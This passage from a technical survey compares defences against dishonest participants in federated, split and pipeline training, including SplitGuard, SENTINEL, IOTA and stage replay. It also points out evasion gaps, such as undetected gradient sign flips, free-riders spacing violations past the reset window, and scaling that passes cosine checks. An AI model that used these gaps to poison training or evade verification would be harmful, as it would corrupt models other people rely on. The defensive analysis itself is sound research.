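Setting the limit too low forces honest clients to shorten their updates, which slows training, but setting it too high lets attackers send longer updates. Updates usually shrink as training continues, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the lengths of their updates, and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of clients reporting false lengths can't move the median far, and the lengths reveal little about the clients' data.

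### Weighting encrypted updates

A server may want to judge an update by its direction as well as its length. FLTrust does this by giving each update a trust score based on the angle between it and an update that the server computes from its own clean data. Calculating the score on encrypted updates requires fully homomorphic encryption, which can both add and multiply encrypted numbers but is very slow.

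In *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each client computes its own trust score, multiplies its update by the score, encrypts the result and proves that it did all this correctly. The server then only has to add encrypted numbers, so the system can use a faster kind of encryption. For a model with 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds using fully homomorphic encryption. Encryption increased the size of an update from 0.6 to 9 MB.

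The proof time looks suspiciously short. The proof has to cover the encryption of every number, but it took only 1.3 seconds to produce, compared with 5.6 seconds for the encryption. Proofs normally take far longer than the calculations they cover, so the implementation may prove less than the design requires.

Fan and colleagues' scheme also needs two servers that don't collude. One adds up the encrypted updates, and the other holds the key. If the two shared what they had, they could read every update.

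Clients need to see the server's own update to calculate their scores, and this helps a poisoner, which can combine the server's direction with one of its own choosing. An update of length 1 with a score of 0.8 still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the server's update, and the poisoner can choose the direction of that component.

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) needs only one server. It uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted numbers, here the weighted sum. Clients again prove that they calculated their weights correctly. As in FLTrust, the server needs a representative clean dataset.

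### Adding updates in groups

The server can avoid most of this cryptography by running secure aggregation separately in small groups. It then receives one sum per group and can apply a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages.

In the running example, groups of five give the server 20 averages. Five dishonest clients can affect at most five, so at least 15 come only from honest clients. With groups of ten, there are only ten averages, and there is about a 33% chance that the five dishonest clients all land in different groups. Half of the averages would then be false, and the median would no longer protect the model.

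Smaller groups make the median safer but give clients less privacy, because each update is hidden among five instead of 100. Drawing new groups every round would help the server identify a client whose groups keep returning strange averages, but the server could also use those averages to learn what is distinctive about an honest hospital's data.

### Short updates, honest training and true data

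A proof that an update is short doesn't show that the client trained at all. In the one-weight example, node A's honest gradient is −16. If the limit is 20, a free-rider can pass by sending −9, copied from the previous step. It can also pass by sending zero, which is below any limit.

A proof of training would expose both, but it takes far longer. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image classifier. A federated client that runs 300 steps before it reports would need about 75 hours to prove one round.

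Some proofs cover only the quality of the result. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), each client proves how closely its model resembles one that the server trained on clean data. Only the clients with the best scores upload their models, which saves bandwidth. Wang and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and leave checking this to other proofs.

Even a proof of training doesn't show that the data are true. Node A's gradient of +16, computed from a false label, is within the limit and would also pass a proof of training. The client can commit to its dataset before the first round and prove that it keeps using the same data. This stops it from switching data later, but the labels it commits to may be false. Showing that a scan is real would take evidence from outside the training, such as a digital signature from the scanner. The signature wouldn't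 confirm the diagnosis a doctor added.

### Checking the server's sum

Clients may also distrust the server, which could alter the model before returning it. Under secure aggregation, a client knows only its own update, so it can't recompute the sum.

Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, let the clients check the sum together. Suppose three clients have the updates (3, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which add up to (6, 6). The check works as follows:

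1. The server sends its answer, (6, 6).
2. Each client hashes the answer and uses the hash to generate random weights. All the clients get the same weights, say (2, 5).
3. Each client multiplies its update by the weights and adds up the products. The results are 26, 12 and 4. The clients exchange these under masks, so that only the total, 42, becomes known.
4. Each client does the same with the server's answer. It gets 2·6 + 5·6 = 42, so it accepts.

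If the server returns (6, 7) instead, the hash changes and gives different weights, such as (1, 3). The clients' results then add up to 24, but the server's answer gives 27. The server can't choose a false answer to suit the weights, because changing the answer changes the weights. Many earlier methods relied on a secret shared by all the clients, and a server that learned it could make a false answer pass the check.

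With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the check adds less than 0.2 seconds and about 8 kilobytes per client, and that amount of data doesn't grow with the model's size. The secure aggregation takes each client almost nine seconds.

The check assumes that clients report their results honestly. A client that colludes with the server can adjust its result to make a false sum pass. A malicious client can also report a wrong number and make the check fail even though the server did nothing wrong.

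### Moving the work into trusted hardware

If the server adds the updates inside a TEE, the program there can read each one and apply any robust rule, while the server's owner sees only the result. Clients can use attestation to confirm which program is running, so they don't need a separate check of the sum. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Papaya system collects updates from phones this way.

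Daly and colleagues describe how Google moved training for Gboard, its Android keyboard, from phones to TEEs on its own servers. Phones used to compute the gradients, and secure aggregation hid them from the server. Now the phones encrypt their training data and upload it for the TEEs to train on.

Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. A key-management service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs and confirm that they apply differential privacy.

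Phones no longer send updates under this arrangement, so they can't send false ones. A free-rider has no training to skip, and an attacker can't multiply its gradient by 100. A phone can still upload false text, and Daly and colleagues describe no test for that, but one phone has little influence. In a run for an English model, each round combined data from 6,500 phones, and no phone contributed to more than three of 5,000 rounds.

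Google's main reasons for the change were privacy and practicality. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million phones over 38 days, because it never selected many phones and others lost their connection. The new system collected data from 17.8 million in about six days. It also trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months. That model worked as well for typists, and its privacy budget (the permitted leakage about any one person) was a third as large.

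The move from analytics to training is recent. Google first used TEEs in Gboard to find words missing from its dictionary (Google Research, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reported another system for collecting statistics. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still listed model training as a promising future use. So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones may need GPUs inside the TEEs.

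The new system also requires users to trust the hardware more. Google houses the machines, and TEEs offer limited protection against an owner who tampers with them. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) identifies ways a Google insider could get around the privacy guarantees by observing the system from outside the TEE.

Gascón and Raykova describe a system that combines both kinds of protection by running secure aggregation inside a TEE, so individual contributions stay encrypted even if the hardware fails. Each phone sends only one message, and small committees of phones help decrypt the total. Google is introducing the system to measure how well Android's safety features work, not to train models.

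Hospitals that aren't allowed to upload their scans, even encrypted, can run the TEE on their own machines. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, in which each hospital trains inside its own TEE and the server checks which program ran before accepting the update. This prevents a hospital from inventing updates as long as it can't break into its own TEE, but the hospital still chooses the scans and labels it trains on.

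## Checking split learning and pipeline training

In split learning and pipeline training, each node holds only some of the model's layers, so it never computes an update for every weight, as each hospital does in federated learning. It sends activations forward and gradients back, and the node that receives them uses them immediately.

Pipeline training removes the comparisons that robust aggregation relies on. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a pipeline may have only one node per stage, so there is no other node to compare its values with. When several nodes share a stage, they process different examples, and activations vary more with the examples than gradients do.

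### How a false value spreads

Suppose a pipeline has three nodes, which multiply their input by 3, 2 and 5. An input of 2 becomes 6, then 12, then 60. If the first node sends 7 instead of 6, the honest nodes after it send 14 and 70. The error grows from 1 to 10, so a checker that looks for deviations of more than 5 would flag the third node, which did its work correctly.

The honest nodes also make wrong updates to their weights, because each one calculates its weight gradient from the activation it received and the gradient passed back to it, and both are now wrong.

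Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a small language model without any checks while dishonest nodes sent noise that stayed within the normal spread of honest values. The final loss rose from 3.82 to 7.68 when the nodes altered activations, but only to 4.18 when they altered gradients. The paper gives two reasons for the difference. First, a false activation affects every later stage in the forward pass and every stage in the backward pass, while a false gradient affects only the earlier stages. Second, activations are much larger numbers than the gradients that stages exchange.

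### What each side can fake in split learning

A hospital that trains a model with a server could send activations from invented scans, send activations from the same scan repeatedly, or attach false labels. The server sees the activations and, in the two-part version, the labels and the loss. It may notice a hospital whose loss never falls, but it cannot tell real scans from plausible fake ones.

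The client sees only the gradients at the cut, not the layers that produced them, so the server could return random numbers, an old gradient, or the gradient for a task of its own choosing. A dishonest server can also steer training so that it can recover the client's private inputs.

A client in federated learning can use its own data to test the model it receives. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) explain in *SplitGuard* that this doesn't work in split learning, because the server can train a proper model on the side and use it whenever the client asks for a test.

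They also tried training a simple classifier on the activations from the client's own layers, hoping it would do badly if the server was dishonest. On handwritten digits, it scored 92.1% with an honest server and 91.5% with one that trained on random labels, so the client could not have told them apart.

### Batches with false labels

SplitGuard instead tests whether the server's gradients depend on the labels. Suppose the client sends an activation of 6, the server's layers pass it through unchanged, and the label is 10. With the squared loss from the one-weight example, an honest server returns 2·(6 − 10) = −8. If the client sends the same activation with a false label of 2, an honest server returns 2·(6 − 2) = +8. A server that ignores the labels returns the same gradient both times.

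The client randomly picks about 10% of its batches and gives them random labels. It doesn't update its own layers on these batches. It then compares three groups of gradients: F, from the false batches, and R₁ and R₂, two random halves of the ordinary ones, which together make up R. For each pair of groups, it measures the angle θ between their sums and the difference d between their average lengths. The score is

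S = [θ(F,R)·d(F,R) − θ(R₁,R₂)·d(R₁,R₂)] / [d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂)]

Suppose the false gradients F and the ordinary gradients R differ by 2 radians in direction and by 3 in length, while the two halves of the ordinary gradients, R₁ and R₂, differ by 0.5 radians and by 1. Then S = (2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1)/(3 + 1), or about 1.4. If the server ignores the labels, F differs from R about as much as R₁ differs from R₂, and S is close to zero. The client converts S to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and suspects the server if the result stays below 0.9.

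Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitGuard on four image datasets, with 100 honest and 100 dishonest runs for each. It detected every dishonest server during the first pass through the data. The table shows how often it wrongly flagged an honest one.

| Images | Early decision | Majority vote over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 0% |
| Clothing | 9% | 0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 2% |
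| Photographs, 100 classes | 90% | 11% |

The early decision came after 2% to 12% of the first pass, and the vote after 55% to 70%. False alarms are more common on harder tasks because a model that has learned little responds to correct labels much as it does to random ones. Waiting longer to decide reduces false alarms but gives a dishonest server more time. If 100 clients each used the vote on the hardest task, about 11 would stop training even though the server was honest.

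SplitGuard made a pass through the ten-class photographs take 22% longer (24.2 seconds instead of 19.7). The finished models were about as accurate as those trained without it, although the server's layers trained on the false labels.

The main weakness is that a server with access to the labels may notice batches with unusually high errors and answer those honestly. The client can make these batches harder to notice by changing only some of the labels. With four false labels in a batch of 64, the expected accuracy on digits falls only from 98% to 92%, and the score still works. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend the U-shaped version, in which the server never sees the labels.

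*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) does not use false batches. The client briefly trains a complete model on about 1% of its data and collects the gradients at its own layers as examples. It then flags the server if most of the recent gradients from the server are unusually far from these examples, relative to the distances between the examples themselves. This detected the known attacks, including one designed to evade SplitGuard, with almost no false alarms. But the client must be able to run the server's layers itself, which may be impossible for a hospital that chose split learning because the model was too large for its computers.

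Neither test shows that the server did the declared computation. A server that saved money by training a smaller model on the correct labels would probably pass SplitGuard. The tests also don't protect the server from a dishonest client.

### Verifiers between the stages

Pipelines have more nodes to compare, and open runs already train this way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline training across the internet as well established. The most developed check for such runs is SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026. It passes every activation and gradient through trusted computers between the stages, called verifiers, without repeating the nodes' work.

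For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all its nodes, giving each new step a weight of one tenth. For example, an old average of 1.0 and a new value of 1.2 give 1.02. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with a weight of one fifth for each new step, and leaves out any values it has flagged. When Dolatabadi and colleagues dropped this history and compared nodes only with the current step's average, 77% of the flagged nodes were honest, and training failed.

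**Four distances.** The verifier measures how far each node's values lie from the running average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap between matching numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales both lists to the same mean and spread, then averages the squared gaps.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of values onto random lines and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other's distribution.

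Suppose the running average is (2, −1, 3, 1) and a node sends (2, 1, 3, −1). The mean absolute difference is 1 and the sign flip ratio is 50%. If the node instead sends double the running average, (4, −2, 6, 2), the sign flip ratio and the normalised distance are both zero, but the mean absolute difference is 1.75. In a test with many kinds of attack, the best single measure had an F1 score of 0.79, and all four measures together scored 0.88.

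**Adaptive thresholds.** The verifier sets its limits using the distances from the last 100 steps. It starts by flagging any distance that is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range from the median. For example, if the median is 1.0 and the middle half of the distances lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the interquartile range is 0.4, so the verifier flags distances below 0.4 or above 1.6. It then widens or narrows these limits to reach a chosen rate of false alarms.

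**Errors from earlier stages.** A verifier that flags a node also notifies the verifiers at later stages that the batch is tainted, so that they don't flag the nodes there for the same error. The batch continues through the pipeline, and the dishonest node receives no sign that it was flagged. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the gradients for that batch with the running average.

**Removal.** The system immediately removes a node that exceeds a limit by a factor of 100. Otherwise, it removes a node after five violations and cancels one violation for every 100 consecutive clean steps. If more than half of a stage's nodes exceed the limits at the same time, the verifier treats this as a change in the training itself and flags no nodes.

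The false alarm rate must be very low for this to work. At 1% per step, an honest node would have about 90 violations in 9,000 steps and would almost certainly lose its place. At 0.01%, the target for activations in the main tests, it would have about one violation.

### What SENTINEL catches

Dolatabadi and colleagues first tested SENTINEL using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 nodes. At each stage that attackers could enter, a quarter of the nodes were dishonest. The tests covered 12 ways of altering activations, one at a time. SENTINEL had a perfect score on nine and at least 0.88 on the other three, and it usually removed an attacker within about six or seven steps.

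The next table shows harder tests, in which 37.5% of the nodes at each of these stages were dishonest and used a mixture of attacks.

| Model | Nodes | F1 score | Final loss | Final loss without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters | 128 | 0.88 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Llama-4, 0.4 billion | 128 | 0.82 | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion | 90 | 0.96 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3, 4 billion | 176 | 0.80 | 3.71 | 3.67 |

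SENTINEL scored above 90% in only one of these four tests, although Dolatabadi and colleagues say it did so consistently. In the largest test, it missed 31% of the dishonest nodes. In the first, about one in six of the nodes it flagged was honest. It protected the models better than it identified the attackers, since the loss stayed close to normal in all four tests.

SENTINEL also ran on 128 separate cloud machines under SWARM, a system that sends each batch to whichever node is free. It flagged no honest nodes and caught two-thirds of the attackers in a mixture of activation and gradient attacks. SWARM's routing adds a risk, because one undetected attacker can send false values to any node in the next stage. The false values could distort the verifiers' averages until an entire stage of honest nodes looked suspicious.

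### What SENTINEL misses

In the main test, SENTINEL caught none of the nodes that flipped the signs of their gradients, whether they flipped all of the signs or only 1%. This is probably because honest gradients change sign from one batch to the next, so the running average gives little indication of which sign is right.

Undetected random sign flips raised the final loss from 3.82 to as much as 3.99, which makes perplexity almost a fifth higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the effect of undetected attacks negligible, which understates this result. They prove that deviations below the threshold leave training near a solution, at a distance that depends on the threshold. The proof doesn't cover backdoors, which they leave out of scope.

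A free-rider could also keep its place by sending one moderately false result every 101 steps, because the system cancels each violation before the next. In the running example, it could submit about 90 false results this way after the first 1,000 steps.

A node could also compute everything it has to send but skip the gradient for its own weights. The verifiers never see that gradient, and computing it takes about a third of the arithmetic in a training step. The node's weights would gradually fall behind those of the other nodes in its stage, but it could pick up some of their progress whenever the stage averages its weights. SENTINEL doesn't check that averaging, so a coordinator would need robust aggregation for it as well.

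*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) checks the averaging differently. IOTA divides the weights into one piece for each pair of nodes in the stage, and both nodes in a pair average the same piece. With ten nodes there are 45 pieces, and each node averages nine of them, each with a different partner. A node that averages incorrectly therefore disagrees with all its honest partners. This exposes false averages but not false weights that a node supplied for averaging.

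### What SENTINEL assumes

The operator has to run the first and last layers itself, because a node there could change the data or the labels before any verifier sees them. It also has to supply honest nodes for a warm-up, so that the averages and thresholds start from honest values. The warm-up lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. In the running example, a single trusted pipeline of ten nodes could do it with a smaller batch.

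Finally, fewer than half of the nodes at each stage may be dishonest. For p stages of d nodes, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment achieves this with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the number of dishonest nodes is no more than

d·p/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

With ten stages of 100 nodes and ε = 5%, the limit is 337 dishonest nodes out of 1,000. With stages of ten nodes, the formula gives no guarantee, but a direct count shows that the risk is small in the running example. If the operator runs the first and last stages, the five dishonest nodes are among the 80 in between. They break the assumption only if all five are in the same stage, which has a probability of about one in 12,000.

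Collusion makes detection harder. SENTINEL still worked when up to 60% of the attackers acted at the same moment, but above that it flagged many more honest nodes. It also caught attackers who knew the method, kept their own running averages and drifted slowly away from them, but an informed attacker might try many other strategies.

### Tracing high losses to nodes

Quinque and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive test for pipelines that send each batch along a random route. The coordinator records each batch's route and final loss, then calculates the average loss of the batches that passed through each node.

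The simulation has five stages of five nodes. The normal loss is 4.5, and a dishonest node raises it by 10%. With one dishonest node, the batches that pass through it have an average loss of 4.95. For each node at the other stages, a fifth of its batches also pass through the dishonest node by chance, so its average is 4.59. Honest nodes at the same stage never share a batch with the dishonest node, so their average stays at 4.5.

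This avoids blaming the nodes next in line, but it has not been shown to work in real training. It also requires truthful reports of the loss and, like other tests based on the loss, can miss backdoors.

### Duplicating the stages

Lu and colleagues have each node repeat the work of the one before it. In the three-stage example, the third node keeps a copy of the second node's weight, 2. The second node sends its input along with its output. If it sends an input of 6 and an output of 13, the third node calculates 6·2 = 12 and raises an alarm because the outputs don't match.

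The second node could try to hide this by reporting an input of 6.5. To prevent that, the first node also sends its output directly to the third, which can then compare the reported input with the true one, 6.

An alarm doesn't show which node is at fault, because the node that raises it may be lying. If a trusted server carries all the data between stages, only two nodes could be at fault. The server can route the batch around both of them so that training continues.

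Lu and colleagues tested this on models with up to seven billion parameters, with an attacker flipping the signs of activations in half of the steps. For the largest model, fine-tuned on scientific abstracts, perplexity was 59 without an attack, 818 with an attack, and 28 with both an attack and the defence. The defended model did better than the unattacked one, probably because skipping layers reduced overfitting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the defence prevents a collapse, but not of how it would affect a well-tuned training run.

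Duplication checks every task but roughly doubles the work. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate that with 320 nodes, 160 would train and 160 would repeat their work, cutting the speed from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. In the running example, duplication adds 1,000,000 tasks. The check fails if both nodes in a pair are dishonest, and comparing their results requires either identical arithmetic or a tolerance for rounding.

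### Replaying one stage

An auditor can avoid most of that work by replaying a random sample of single-stage tasks, without running the rest of the model. Each replay requires the stage's weights and optimizer state from before the step, the activations from the previous stage and the gradients from the next stage.

A replay also clears honest nodes that received false values. In the example where the first node sends 7 instead of 6, the auditor replays the second stage on 7 and gets 14, which matches what the second node sent. The auditor finds an error only by replaying the first stage, which gives 6.

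The inputs therefore have to be fixed before the auditor chooses a task to check. The sender and the receiver can each commit to a hash of the data passed between them, or a trusted carrier can record the hash. If only the receiver commits, it can make up an input that matches its output.

Quinque and colleagues use replay in IOTA, a system for open training runs on Bittensor. The nodes upload their activations to shared storage. A validator secretly picks a node, copies its state when the stage synchronises, and repeats its forward and backward passes. The validator accepts the node's work if the cosine similarity between their results is high enough.

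Cosine similarity is a weak test on its own, because it measures direction and ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) have a perfect similarity of 1, so a node could multiply its activations by 100 and pass. A limit on the difference between the two vectors would catch this.

In the running example, replaying 3% of the tasks adds little computation, but handling the data takes more effort. If a task covers 2,500 tokens, each with 4,096 16-bit activations, its incoming activations and gradients take up 41 megabytes. Storing them for all the tasks would take 41 terabytes, but if the auditor selects tasks for replay within ten steps of their completion, each node needs to keep only about 400 megabytes.

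Uploading the weights is a bigger problem. One of ten stages of a model with 8.6 billion parameters has 860 million weights, which take up about 8.6 gigabytes together with the two running averages that many optimizers keep. A node would have to upload 2.6 terabytes for the auditor to replay 300 separate steps. The auditor can cut this to a tenth by replaying 30 stretches of ten consecutive steps, but this gives a node that bunches its false results together a better chance of escaping detection.

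Replay is also slow to stop an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a random sample is likely to expose the attacking node.

### Cost and privacy

For SplitGuard, the table treats the 100 nodes as clients that train with a server. The other rows use the pipeline of ten stages.

| Method | Extra work in the running example | Who receives additional data |
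|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard | 100,000 tasks with false labels, which don't train the client's layers | nobody |
| SENTINEL | almost none on the GPUs | verifiers see all activations and gradients |
| Duplicated stages | 1,000,000 tasks | each node gets the previous stage's weights and inputs |
| Replay of 3% | 30,000 tasks, plus storage and uploads | auditors get the weights and inputs of the stages they replay |

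SENTINEL's verifiers need only ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU node. With one verifier for every four nodes, as in their SWARM test, this adds about 3% to the cost of the machines. Some pipelines already use trusted computers to carry data between stages, and these could also do the checking.

The extra access matters a great deal for hospitals, because activations from the early layers can reveal the scans. It is a minor concern in an open run on public text, though an operator trying to prevent copying of the model may not want to give each node two stages.

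Split learning still allows a limited form of replay. An auditor could check the server's work using the activations, the labels and the server's weights, without receiving the scans. The hospital would have to trust the auditor with activations that it already sends to the server. Checking the hospital's layers would require the scans, a trusted execution environment at the hospital, or a zero-knowledge proof, which would have to cover only those few layers.
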